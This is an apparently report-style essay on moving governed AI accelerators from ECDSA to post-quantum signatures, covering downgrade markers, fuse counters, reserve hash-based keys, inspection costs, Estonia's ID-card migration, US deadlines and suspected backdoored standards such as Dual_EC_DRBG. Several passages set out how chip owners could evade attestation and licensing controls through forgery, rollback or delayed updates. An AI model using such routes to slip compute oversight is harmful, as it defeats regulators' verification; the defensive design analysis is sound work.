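Housley (2015), in *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms*, an internet standards document, argues for agility because every algorithm ages, and a protocol built around one can be very hard to replace. The first Wi-Fi standard offered only one encryption method, WEP, and tied many details of the protocol to it, so replacing WEP when it turned out to be weak took an enormous effort. The move from SHA-1 to SHA-256 took more than five years to reach widespread use, even though the specifications were simple and written promptly.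 For many consumer devices, the new firmware was hard to find or didn't exist.

Barker and colleagues, including Housley, add that changing a protocol's version number usually takes standards bodies a lot of work. They find agility easier when each message names its algorithm, but they also warn against unnecessary options and want designers to remove algorithms that are no longer allowed. Housley would ideally have two independent suites, a primary and a secondary, which is close to Langley's "maybe two". The remaining dispute is whether to replace one algorithm or the whole version.

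In *Post Quantum WireGuard, WireGuard v2, ongoing AI discoveries, and so forth*, Donenfeld (2026) announced on 2 December that he had begun investigating a second version of WireGuard, and admitted that fitting post-quantum algorithms into its compact design was difficult. IPsec, an older standard for the same job, lets the two sides negotiate which algorithms to use. Cloudflare already offers its customers a post-quantum key exchange for IPsec that works with Cisco and Fortinet equipment, and a July draft by Fluhrer (2026) would add post-quantum signatures through IPsec's existing authentication method. The protocol that negotiates has clearly added algorithms faster, but this doesn't show how quickly its users will give up the old ones.

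### Replacing a version that is in silicon

Replacing the whole version suits the parts of a chip that run updatable firmware. A manufacturer could ship attestation firmware that signs with ML-DSA and ECDSA, and later a version that signs with something else, without offering a choice of algorithms in either. This would be easier for the manufacturer than for Donenfeld, because the manufacturer writes the software for every chip and a regulator can set the date of the change.

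Changing the firmware check in read-only memory, by contrast, requires a new chip, and Housley notes that high-end data-centre equipment may need whole boards replaced to change an algorithm. If accelerators cost $30,000 each, replacing the example fleet of one million would cost $30 billion.

A menu of algorithms would not solve this, because read-only code can only offer algorithms that existed when the factory made the chip. Barker and colleagues recommend choosing the most conservative version of any function that nobody can update, and say that a boot signature scheme must stay secure for the device's whole life. The boot code therefore has a fixed suite of algorithms.

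### Signing the negotiation

Chips and verifiers of different ages will still have to agree on an algorithm. TLS 1.3 protects this kind of agreement between a browser and a server by having the server sign a hash of all the messages so far, including the browser's original list of supported algorithms. If an attacker has deleted an option from that list, the signature check fails.

An attacker could try to avoid this by making both sides fall back to TLS 1.2, where the signature covers less. A server that supports TLS 1.3 but agrees to use TLS 1.2 ends its random number with eight fixed bytes, the letters "DOWNGRD" followed by a byte with the value 1. A browser that asked for TLS 1.3 recognises this marker and closes the connection. In most TLS 1.2 connections the server signs the random number, so the attacker can't erase the marker. The marker gives no protection in the old RSA mode, where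 the server signs nothing at this stage.

A governed chip could include a similar marker in every report it signs with ECDSA alone, stating that it also supports ML-DSA. If the owner had deleted ML-DSA from the verifier's request, the verifier would detect the contradiction and reject the report. The marker adds a few bytes and works until someone breaks ECDSA, after which a forger can leave it out. The manufacturer can make the protection last longer by putting the same statement in the chip's endorsement and signing the endorsement with a hash-based scheme.

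### A minimum set by the verifier

A verifier can also refuse weak algorithms outright. This stops a forger who could get past a verifier that only ranks them last by offering only a weak one. The current TLS standard, IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, uses both approaches. It forbids MD5 entirely but tolerates SHA-1 in certificates, requiring browsers to list it after everything else.

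Standards for device identity tend to let the verifier decide which algorithms to accept. IEEE 802's *Proposed Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Amendment to 802.1AR-2018*, from July 2025, recommends adding ML-DSA "and not subtracting anything". An earlier IEEE 802 draft raises the question of whether the amendment should deal with downgrade attacks but doesn't answer it.

The verifier can give each genuine chip its own minimum algorithm suite, using a register compiled before anyone can forge endorsements. A single minimum for all chips would exclude every old chip, and a lower one for old chips would let in forged ones. With the register, a forger who impersonates a 2027 chip has to meet the 2027 minimum. Each entry holds a 32-byte hash of the device key and one byte for the minimum suite, so a register of a million chips takes 33 megabytes.

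Requiring two signatures is more awkward. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025) states that the standard does not support hybrids and cannot negotiate two signature algorithms at once. A verifier that requires both ECDSA and ML-DSA would have to either run the exchange twice with the same nonce and check that both reports give the same measurement, or have the chip put a second signature inside the report.

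Setting a minimum for what the verifier accepts is the cheapest of these defences and the only one the verifier's operator can reverse the same day. But it doesn't protect firmware and licence checks, because the chip does those itself.

### Counters that only go up

Suppose version 5 of a chip's firmware accepts licences signed with ECDSA, and version 6 refuses them. To stop owners from rolling back to version 5, the manufacturer raises the minimum version in the chip's fuses to 6.

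The manufacturer should install version 6, confirm that chips running it start and report normally, and only then burn the fuse. Until the fuse is burned, the chips can go back to version 5 if version 6 is faulty.

The counter stops the owner from reversing the retirement, but not the manufacturer, who can sign a version 7 that accepts ECDSA again. Anyone who can forge the boot signature could do the same, so the counter is only as secure as that signature. Revoking a key in fuses binds the manufacturer too, but none of the boot fuses that CHIPS Alliance lists for Caliptra turns off a whole algorithm. A designer could add a fuse for each algorithm and circuits that disable the algorithm once its fuse is blown. States that distrust the manufacturer might insist on this, but they couldn't undo their own mistakes either.

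### A key held in reserve

None of these methods lets a chip replace the algorithm that protects its own updates once that algorithm has failed. To allow this, the manufacturer can create a hash-based key before selling the first chip, store the hash of its public half in every chip, and lock the private half in a vault. The manufacturer uses this key only to authorise a change of algorithm. A forger who has broken both ECDSA and ML-DSA still cannot sign such a change.

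Since at least 2017, WireGuard has similarly let two computers add a shared 256-bit secret to their connection as a precaution against quantum computers. In December 2026, Donenfeld recommended this option to worried users while he works on the new version. However, the two computers first need a secure way to share the secret.

Housley's document raises a serious objection to reserves. He wants a fallback different enough to survive an attack on the main algorithm, but he also says people must use it routinely, because bugs go unnoticed in rarely used code. A key that stays in a vault for eight years could fail as badly as the version numbers in TLS did.

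A chip's boot code can verify one hash-based signature at every start while the reserve key that made it stays in the vault. The signature would be on a small program called the checker, which would contain the rules for everything else, including which signatures firmware and licences need. The manufacturer would use the reserve key once to sign the first checker, and again only when the rules change. Because the verification code would run at every boot, a fault in it would show up before the chips left the factory. With SLH-DSA, the check would take roughly a millisecond at Caliptra's clock speed, if each hash takes 100 cycles.

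SLH-DSA suits this job better than LMS because the manufacturer will want copies of the key in several vaults, and copies of an LMS key would have to share a counter. If procurement rules require LMS, each vault can hold its own block of one-time keys.

The reserve key is also the most valuable target in the system, since whoever controls it can rewrite the rules for a million chips. The boot code could require signatures from several holders, as Petrie and Aarne propose for ordinary updates. But if too many holders lose their keys, no one can change the fleet's rules again.

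### What can go wrong when retirement is permanent

The alarm may be false. *Eine Mail mit Archiv* (2026), a German blog post of 3 December, describes reports that an AI laboratory had made it much easier to factor large numbers, and that elliptic curves were also at risk. No evidence had appeared by then, yet the US National Security Agency had just advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. The move was sensible anyway, but a manufacturer that burned fuses that day would have retired ECDSA because of a rumour. Alarms can also push people in the wrong direction. Housley recalls that after BEAST, an attack on how TLS used its ciphers, many websites switched from modern algorithms to older, weaker ones.

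A manufacturer can suspend an algorithm before retiring it permanently, in case the reported attack turns out to be wrong. Verifiers and updated firmware stop accepting the algorithm at once, but the fuse that makes the change permanent is blown only after a delay. In 2024, a claimed quantum attack on lattice cryptography stood for eight days before it was found to be mistaken, so a 30-day delay would have been long enough. During the delay, an owner can still reinstall the old firmware, but the firmware measurement will reveal this and the verifier can reject the chip. The system that secures internet domain names uses a similar delay for new root keys. Its software can revoke a key immediately, but normally monitors a new one for 30 days before trusting it.

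The new algorithm may also fail after the old one has been removed. Barker and colleagues warn that knowledge of a new algorithm is always imperfect, so nobody can be completely sure that it is safe to remove the old one. This matters most when the chip accepts either of two signatures, because if it requires both, the manufacturer can leave the old algorithm in place for years while confidence in the new one grows.

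Fuses can also run out. Caliptra allows 128 increases to the minimum version, so a manufacturer that raised it with every weekly release would use them up in about two and a half years.

An attacker may also want to cause a retirement. If a chip accepts any retirement order with a valid manufacturer's signature, a forger who has broken ECDSA could sign an order to retire ML-DSA. The chip would then trust only ECDSA, whose signatures the forger can fake. If the chip instead required both signatures, retiring either algorithm without changing that rule would stop it from accepting any firmware. Only the reserve key should therefore be able to authorise a retirement, and the chip should refuse any order that would leave it without a working algorithm.

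A chip could come from the factory with a rule to refuse ECDSA from 2032 onwards. This might avoid the need for orders, but the chip would need a clock that its owner cannot change. Caliptra puts start and end dates in the certificates that its firmware layers issue. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra copies these dates from the signed firmware image, and the owner's dates take precedence over the manufacturer's. Copying dates does not require a clock on the chip, so it cannot establish the current date.

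The chip could instead remember the latest date in any signed message it has received. WireGuard does this to reject old messages, and Donenfeld explains that forgetting the date after a restart does no harm there. On a governed chip it would, because the owner could erase the date by cutting the power. Even if the chip stored the date permanently, the owner could keep it from advancing by withholding new messages. Expiring licences fix this, since the chip stops working without new ones, but they also let anyone who can forge the signatures on dates advance every chip's date to 2032 and retire the old algorithms early. For chips without licences, it is safer to let the verifier enforce the retirement date.

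### Two failures in one chip's life

Suppose the example fleet goes on sale in 2027 with the reserve key and checker described above. Each chip also has an SLH-DSA device key, which the manufacturer endorses at the factory but nobody uses at first. The dates of the two failures are invented.

| Event | Signatures needed on firmware and licences | Signatures needed on reports | What becomes permanent |
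|---|---|---|---|
| Sale, 2027 | ECDSA and ML-DSA | ECDSA and ML-DSA | Boot code and the reserve key's hash |
| ECDSA falls, 2031 | ECDSA and ML-DSA | ECDSA and ML-DSA | Nothing |
| Trial of checker 2, late 2031 | ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, with the old pair still valid on licences for three months | ML-DSA and SLH-DSA | Nothing |
| Minimum raised to checker 2, 2032 | ML-DSA and SLH-DSA | ML-DSA and SLH-DSA | Checker 1 can never run again |
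| ML-DSA doubted, 2034 | ML-DSA and SLH-DSA | ML-DSA and SLH-DSA | Nothing |

When ECDSA is broken, forgers can produce the ECDSA signature in each pair, but they still need the ML-DSA signature. So the manufacturer has time to sign checker 2 with the reserve key and test it on a thousand chips. If checker 2 has a fault, those chips return to checker 1.

Owners already hold three-month licences signed with the old pair, so checker 2 must accept them until they expire. This is the riskiest period in the sequence, because if ML-DSA were broken during those three months, a forger could sign licences with the old pair. The manufacturer then burns one fuse, which permanently disables checker 1. After that, no owner can bring ECDSA back, but the holders of the reserve key still could by signing a new checker that accepts it.

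In 2034 a researcher publishes an attack on ML-DSA, and experts disagree about whether it works. The chips need no emergency change while the question is open, because a forger would also have to break SLH-DSA. If the attack does work, the manufacturer can sign a third checker that replaces ML-DSA with a newer scheme, provided the chips have enough memory and processing power to run it. Until then, protection against forgery depends on the hash function behind SLH-DSA. The reserve key depends on the same function, so if it failed, the only remedy would be new chips.

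A chip that accepted any one of the three signatures would be much harder to manage. In 2031 its manufacturer would have to retire ECDSA across a million chips before forgers could use it. In 2034 the manufacturer would have to decide within days whether to retire ML-DSA as well, at the risk of discarding a sound algorithm or leaving a broken one in service.

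## How would chips already in use be moved to a new algorithm?

Most accelerators in use have no reserve key and can sign their attestation reports with only one scheme. The H100, for example, signs only with ECDSA. Its manufacturer can add a new scheme through a firmware update, but the new signatures can't be trusted until someone vouches for the key that makes them. Vouching for that key is easy while ECDSA is secure, but once ECDSA is broken, it depends on secrets stored in advance or on people with access to the chips.

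Suppose the example fleet of one million chips was sold with only ECDSA device keys, and with boot code that requires both an ECDSA and an LMS signature on firmware, as Caliptra 1.x allows. Chips whose boot code checks only ECDSA could follow the same steps, but anyone who broke ECDSA could then forge firmware that undoes the whole migration, and only new hardware fixes that weakness.

### The order of work

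On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency published six steps, which *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reproduces. Operators should find out where they use cryptography, update their web connections, set up new certificate authorities, replace certificates, update software and firmware, and sort through whatever they cannot upgrade. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that some steps depend on others, since new certificates can't be issued until the new authorities exist. It estimates that the steps will take months to years, and takes the agency's "immediate" to refer to starting the work, not finishing it.

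For a governed chip, the firmware has to come before the certificates, because the key that a certificate vouches for does not exist until new firmware generates it:

1. The manufacturer, owners and verifiers list every place where a chip or server checks a signature, which algorithm it uses, and whether anyone can change it.
2. Verifiers update their software to read ML-DSA signatures. The manufacturer then ships firmware that can make and check them.
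3. Each chip generates a new device key.
4. The manufacturer confirms that the new key is inside a genuine chip and endorses it.
5. Chips sign with both schemes, and verifiers require both signatures from every chip that has a new key.
6. Verifiers stop accepting reports signed with ECDSA alone, and chips stop accepting licences and updates signed that way.

The first step, taking an inventory of the cryptography in use, can be a large job. Steve Orrin, Intel's chief technologist for federal customers, told Boger that a scan of an ordinary Windows laptop had found about 20,000 cryptographic items, roughly 5,000 of them distinct. Only those that somebody relies on for security have to move first. Orrin also warned that most inventories miss the firmware beneath the operating system, where a governed chip does its most important checks. A forgotten ECDSA check on a laptop may never matter,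 but the owner of a governed chip may look for one to exploit.

Verifiers go first in step 2 because a chip that sent signatures its verifier couldn't read would appear to be breaking the rules.

### While the old key can still vouch

Before the break, endorsing a new key takes two signatures. The chip signs a voucher with its old key, and the manufacturer answers with an endorsement:

voucher = Sign(old device key; new public key ‖ measurement ‖ nonce)

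endorsement = Sign(manufacturer's new root key; serial number ‖ new public key)

The measurement shows which firmware produced the voucher, so an owner cannot use altered firmware to get a key stored on a laptop endorsed. The chip also signs the nonce with the new key to prove that it holds the private half. If the manufacturer's new root uses SLH-DSA, the manufacturer can sign endorsements for the whole fleet in about a day.

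Once ECDSA is broken, anyone who can compute a chip's old private key can sign a voucher for any new key. A manufacturer that trusted the voucher could end up endorsing a key held on a laptop instead of in the chip. Endorsements issued before the break remain valid because the manufacturer signs them with SLH-DSA. The manufacturer can therefore endorse new keys now and decide later when to retire ECDSA.

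A slow quantum computer would leave the manufacturer some time to move its chips to a new algorithm. A forger with one neutral-atom machine that took ten days to break each key could fake only about 36 vouchers a year, provided that the manufacturer had listed its genuine device keys before the break and stopped relying on its old ECDSA root. There would be no time to move the chips if a mathematical attack took only minutes on an ordinary computer. If the break were secret, the manufacturer wouldn't know that forgery had become possible.

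In the same session, the chip could generate an SLH-DSA key as well as an ML-DSA one and sign both with its old ECDSA key, and it need not start using either immediately. An SLH-DSA public key takes 64 bytes, so a register of these keys for a million chips would take 64 megabytes. This would give chips already on the market a backup that their designers never planned, although a key that firmware holds in ordinary memory is easier to steal than one in a protected circuit. Adding the second key is probably the easiest precaution available for the current generation of accelerators, but it has to be done before ECDSA is broken.

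### Three routes after the break

To endorse a new device key, the manufacturer needs a way to authenticate the chip. Its own reserve key doesn't provide one, because that key only lets the chip authenticate the manufacturer.

The best way to vouch for a chip's new key is with a hash-based reserve key in the chip. The chip signs the voucher with the reserve key instead of the broken one, and anyone with the register can check the signature. Because the chip would need the reserve key only once or twice, even a single one-time key like those in LMS would do. The chip would have to burn a fuse before signing, so that its owner could not get a second signature for a different new key.

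The second possibility is a symmetric secret, a random number that the factory puts in the chip and also keeps in a database. The chip proves that it knows the secret by sending

tag = H(secret ‖ new public key ‖ nonce),

and the manufacturer computes the same tag from its own copy. (Working systems use a slightly more elaborate formula, HMAC.) Shor's algorithm does not help against this. Intel has used the method for years in SGX, a feature that isolates sensitive programs on its processors. It burns a provisioning secret into each processor and keeps a copy, and the processor later uses the secret to show that it is genuine and obtain an attestation key.

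But anyone who has the database can impersonate every chip in it. In 2015 The Intercept reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that British and American intelligence agencies had broken into Gemalto, a maker of SIM cards, to copy the secrets that the cards share with phone networks. Gemalto found signs of an intrusion but denied that the intruders could have taken them on a large scale. A foreign government would also need the secret to check a chip's tag, and could then forge tags itself. The factory could give each party to an agreement a separate secret for every chip, so that each could do its own checking, but each would then have to protect its own database for as long as the chips last.

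If a chip has no reserve key or shared secret, an inspector has to visit it. The inspector would check its markings and construction to confirm that it was genuine, connect to it directly so that the owner could not relay messages from another machine, and record the new public key. If this took 15 minutes per chip, or two hours for an eight-chip server, the whole fleet of one million chips would take 250,000 hours, about 156 years of work for one inspector. At $100 an hour, that would cost $25 million, less than a tenth of one per cent of the $30 billion needed to replace the fleet. The main difficulties are getting access to the chips and finding enough inspectors. A team of 100 would need about 19 months.

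| Route | Needed in advance | Cost for one million chips | Chips it reaches | Whom the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old key vouches, before the break | Nothing | About a day of signing | Any chip that takes the update | Manufacturer, to endorse honestly |
| Hash-based reserve key | One extra key per chip, registered before the break | A 64-megabyte public register | Chips that have one | Whoever compiled the register, though anyone can check signatures against it |
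| Shared secret | A secret in every chip | A 32-megabyte database, guarded for the chips' whole life | Chips that have one | Whoever holds the database, completely |
| Physical inspection | Nothing | 156 inspector-years, about $25 million | Chips that the owner will show | Inspectors and their instruments |

### When the owner prefers the old algorithm

People usually update their software because the update protects them, but a governed chip's signatures protect other people from its owner. An owner who expects to be able to forge ECDSA signatures, or who wants the option of disowning old reports, benefits from staying on the old scheme and has an incentive to blame technical problems for the delay.

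An expiry date does not by itself make owners replace a certificate. Personal computers use certificates from 2011 to check the software that starts them, and these began to expire in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a computer that misses the replacement will "still start and operate normally". That is the right choice for people's laptops, but a regulator who did the same with AI chips could not use expiry to make a reluctant owner switch.

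Expiring licences set a deadline for installing the update. Suppose each chip needs a new licence every three months, as in Petrie and Aarne's example, and from 1 January every new licence requires the migration firmware. By the start of April, the last old licences will have expired and every chip without the update will have stopped.

But the licence can force owners to update only while ECDSA is secure. A chip that has not updated still accepts licences signed with ECDSA, so an owner who can forge those signatures can renew its own licences indefinitely without installing the update. The regulator therefore has to start the three months early enough for them to end before ECDSA is broken. Ideally, the chip would have required two signatures on licences from the day of sale.

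Few of today's accelerators have any licensing. Without it, a chip keeps computing even if a verifier rejects its reports. A manufacturer could try to require new firmware by contract. NVIDIA, for example, plans to require overseas cloud firms to run its tracking software, and could perhaps add a firmware requirement to the same terms. Contracts would have no effect on anyone who obtained smuggled chips.

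Some honest owners will be late too. A data centre without an internet connection can take the update on a disk and return the vouchers by courier, but the manufacturer's nonce must then stay valid for days instead of seconds. If a forger needs only ten minutes per key, they can forge many vouchers in that time. Chips that sat in a warehouse throughout the migration have the same problem, because an owner may first switch them on after the old algorithm is broken. Unless these chips have a reserve key or a shared secret, somebody will have to inspect them.

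### How Estonia moved its identity cards

Estonia moved hundreds of thousands of identity-card chips to a new algorithm after the ROCA flaw made their keys unsafe. It was unusually well prepared because it could already update cards remotely. In March 2016, more than a year before Estonia was told of the flaw, the state information-systems authority (RIA) announced a remote update of card certificates to the SHA-2 family of hash functions in *Remote updating of Estonian ID card certificates begins today* (2016). When the flaw later forced a renewal, most owners could do it from home, but owners of 18,000 cards that predated the remote system had to go to a service point, according to ERR News' *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely*.

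The flaw affected about 800,000 Estonian ID cards, and the government suspended the certificates of 760,000 of them in early November 2017. Owners updated around 330,000 cards in the following month, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), but only about 141,000 more in the next sixteen weeks. RIA's *ID-cards can be renewed until late Saturday night* (2018) reports a total of 471,000 by 28 March 2018, of which 132,000 had required a visit to a service point. Owners updated another 23,000 in the last few days before the government revoked the remaining certificates on 1 April.

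RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) gives a final count of 494,000 cards renewed in about five months. That is 95 per cent of the cards that people used electronically but only about 62 per cent of all affected cards. RIA knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaw.

In the example fleet, the first rate would leave 50,000 chips on the old algorithm and the second 380,000. A chip manufacturer has some advantages over Estonia, since its customers are companies with technical staff and a single operator can update thousands of chips in a night. But RIA thought most of the Estonians who didn't renew were children or older people who had never logged in to a government service, and they lost only a function they didn't use. In a governed fleet, the owners who didn't update would include anyone with something to hide.

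### What the last three per cent could do

If 97 per cent of a fleet of one million chips migrates, a slightly higher share than Estonia's active users achieved, 30,000 chips will remain on the old algorithm. Those chips would matter more if many of them were in one place.

| Cluster | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, trained in 2024 | 2,048 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, trained by Meta in 2024 | Up to 16,000 |
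| Chips left over at 97 per cent | 30,000 |
| xAI's Colossus site in 2025 | About 200,000 |

The largest sites have grown since 2025, so 30,000 chips would not match the leading developers' hardware. That is still almost twice as many as Meta used for its largest model of 2024 and nearly fifteen times as many as DeepSeek used. If each chip performed like an H100 and ran at 40 per cent of its peak, they could carry out 10^26 operations, the training threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, in a little over three months. Chips sold in 2027 will be faster than the H100 and would need less time.

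The same 30,000 chips would hardly matter if they were spread among 3,000 owners with ten each, so a completion rate is of little use without a breakdown by owner. The fleet would need a rate of 99.8 per cent to leave fewer chips on the old algorithm, wherever they were, than DeepSeek's cluster contained.

Replacing all 30,000 chips would cost $900 million. Inspecting them would cost about $750,000 and take 7,500 hours, less than five years of one inspector's time. Owners who are merely slow would presumably choose inspection. The migration would also have helped the regulator by narrowing a million indistinguishable chips to a list of 30,000 serial numbers that need an explanation.

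### What the official timetable requires, and of whom

The US government has published several deadlines for giving up ECDSA and RSA. They differ in what they cover.

| Date | Requirement | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must support the NSA's post-quantum suite, CNSA 2.0 | National security systems and their suppliers |
| 2030 | Firmware signatures must use CNSA 2.0 exclusively | National security systems and their suppliers |
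| 31 December 2030 | Post-quantum key establishment under Executive Order 14412 | Other federal systems of high value or high impact |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates ECDSA and RSA | Users of NIST's standards |
| 2031 | All national security systems should be quantum-resistant | National security systems |
| 31 December 2031 | Post-quantum signatures under Executive Order 14412 | Other federal systems of high value or high impact |
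| After 2035 | NIST disallows ECDSA and RSA | Users of NIST's standards |

CNSA 2.0 is the strictest. Otto (2026) describes its rule for new purchases in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, and *The 2027 Procurement Gate* notes an exception for products that already hold an approved validation, which remain acceptable until it expires. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) says that equipment already in use must be upgraded or obtain a waiver, and warns that upgrading may require new hardware. It puts firmware first because the algorithm that checks firmware is often fixed for the life of the system. In 2024 the agency aimed to finish the transition by 2035, but slides by Stern (2026), an NSA official, give 2031.

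The agency repeats the warning more urgently in its December 2026 advisory. In the accompanying statement, NSA (2026) gives special attention to firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, because they may be impossible to change after purchase. It tells buyers to demand quantum-resistant versions, plan replacements for equipment already in the field, and ensure that systems have spare memory and processing power for later algorithms. This advice applies directly to accelerators, but NSA wrote it for national security systems.

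Attestation depends on signatures, and Executive Order 14412, published in June (Federal Register, 2026), gives federal systems until the end of 2031 to move signatures to a new algorithm. The 2030 deadline that news reports often cite applies to key establishment, the step in which two computers agree on an encryption key. The order excludes national security systems from both deadlines because they follow the NSA's rules.

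NIST's dates come from the final version of its transition report, by Moody and colleagues. Users may keep using a deprecated algorithm at their own risk until it is disallowed. The five years between the two stages are meant for lower-risk systems and older technology, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). NIST estimates that adoption of new algorithms across deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years, longer than an accelerator lasts. A government audit from October found that none of 24 large federal agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory practices it examined.

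Official testing may delay even those who want to comply. R Street Institute counts only 16 post-quantum implementations with the federal certificate for cryptographic modules as of September 2026. *The 2027 Procurement Gate* cites an average validation time of 579 days in early 2024. That is 19 months, but a chip that accepts any of three algorithms must drop a broken one within 16. The executive order directs NIST to speed up the process. Hardware changes take even longer. Orrin says a new feature in an Intel processor takes five years to reach the market, which is why Intel has built hash-based firmware signatures into its last five generations of chips.

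These rules apply to an AI chip that the US government buys for one of the systems they cover, but not to the same model in a commercial data centre or one exported to a private buyer. The NSA says explicitly that it is not telling anyone outside national security systems and the defence industry which algorithms to use.

The order's section on contractors could reach further, because it calls for a proposed rule by about 19 December 2026 that would require "covered contractors" to comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. Depending on who counts as covered, the rule might apply to the large cloud companies that sell to the government, and so to a good share of the world's accelerators. Two of these companies, Google and Microsoft, already intend to complete their migrations by 2029, according to Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal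 Post-Quantum Deadlines*.

Otherwise, a private company could buy an accelerator in January 2027 that signs its reports with ECDSA alone, and retire it in 2035 without any of these deadlines ever requiring an update.

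## How can rival states agree on which algorithms to trust?

A Chinese official reading the American timetable would notice that the United States also chose the replacement algorithms. Any agreement between rivals on AI chips requires both sides to rely on the same attestation reports. A state that secretly knew a weakness in the agreed signature scheme could forge those reports, or sign firmware for the other side's chips, for as long as everyone else trusted the scheme. That state would also have a reason to recommend the scheme. No state can prove that its own mathematicians know of no weakness, so rivals may suspect even honest advice.

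### Dual_EC_DRBG

The standard precedent is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST published in 2006 and the NSA had promoted. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on the curve P-256. If *s* is the generator's secret state and x( ) means the first coordinate of a point, each step computes

output = x(*sQ*), without its first 16 bits

next *s* = x(*sP*).

The standard printed *P* and *Q* without showing where *Q* came from. If whoever picked the points knew a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*, they could take one output, try all 65,536 values of the missing bits, and recover the point *sQ*. Multiplying it by *e* gives *sP*, whose first coordinate is the generator's next state. They could then predict all of its later output.

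Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007, though they could not show that anyone knew *e*. In September 2013 newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard. NIST then advised against using the generator and withdrew it in 2014. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, treats the back door as a fact, while Aarne and Petrie call it speculation.

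A generator like this would be enough to defeat attestation. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, *u* and *v*, and the signer needs a fresh secret number *k* to make it. Anyone who learns *k* can compute the private key,

*d* = (*vk* − *h*)/*u* (mod *n*),

where *h* is the hash of the message and *n* is a public constant. A chip that sent out a random nonce and then drew *k* from the same generator would give away its device key with its first report.

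A state that plants a weakness in a shared standard also can't count on being the only one to use it. The network company Juniper used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with its own *Q*, and in 2012 an intruder replaced that *Q* with another. Juniper did not announce the tampering until December 2015.

People have also suspected constants that turned out not to be rigged. The NSA supplied the seeds from which NIST derived P-256 and its other curves, and nobody could say how the agency had chosen them. Someone who knew of a rare class of weak curves could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. In October 2026 a team at Anthropic found how the seeds were generated. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that they came from an ordinary random number generator that started from the time of day in 1997–98. Two years contain about 63 million seconds,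 so anyone searching for a weak curve could have tried only about 2^26 starting points, rather than 2^160 possible seeds. Nobody has yet explained why the method yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published.

Robinson (2026) says in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that old doubts about the constants in NIST's curves had weakened trust, and that the answer strengthens confidence. But the answer came 26 years after NIST published the curves, more than three times the service life of the example fleet, and it settled only whether the constants were chosen honestly. Less than seven weeks later, American agencies issued a warning that some cryptographers think concerns these curves.

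### National standards

China has had its own signature standard, SM2, since 2010. It is an elliptic-curve scheme that uses a 256-bit curve chosen in China and a Chinese hash function, SM3. Under the cryptography law that took effect in 2020, operators of critical systems must use approved commercial algorithms, which in practice means the SM family. ISO has adopted both SM2 and SM3, and SPDM already lists SM2 among its signature options. An accelerator could therefore sign reports for a Chinese verifier without a new protocol, but SM2 is as vulnerable to Shor's algorithm as ECDSA is.

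In February 2025 a Chinese standards institute invited proposals from around the world for new public-key algorithms, hash functions and ciphers that resist quantum computers. NIST took almost eight years to go from its call for proposals to its first post-quantum standards. China may be faster, since it can build on published work, but its standards could easily arrive after chips sold in 2027 are in service.

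Other countries have their own schemes too. South Korea selected two post-quantum signature schemes in January 2025, and Russia has its own signature standard and its own hash function, Streebog. Streebog's designers said they chose one of its tables at random, but in 2019 the French cryptographer Léo Perrin showed that the table has a structure far too regular to have arisen by chance. Nobody has found an attack that uses this structure, but a foreign verifier would still be right to ask why the designers misdescribed the table.

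By comparison, ML-DSA has a good claim to international trust. Its designers worked mostly in Europe, and cryptographers around the world spent years attacking it in an open competition. But a rival can't check whether the NSA knows of a weakness that they missed.

### The discoveries of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies named no algorithm or company in the statement, which NSA published, and assessed that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's advice to migrate.

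The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice results that Anthropic had just published (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not say which algorithms it affected or whether the attack needed a quantum computer. He expected exploitation to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals. The centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

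On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were the companies. They said in their statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, that the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, and that NIST's post-quantum standards do not share them. Both are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that RSA and the larger curve P-384 might be adequate for now. If he is right, Intel's TDX, which attests with P-256, is at greater risk than NVIDIA's H100, which uses P-384. His evidence is indirect, since he relies on which algorithms the NSA told operators to remove. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance doesn't call those algorithms weakened and that none had approval for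 national security systems anyway. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken in the cryptographer's sense, which can mean an attack that is still impractical. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) includes both views.

### The dispute over secrecy

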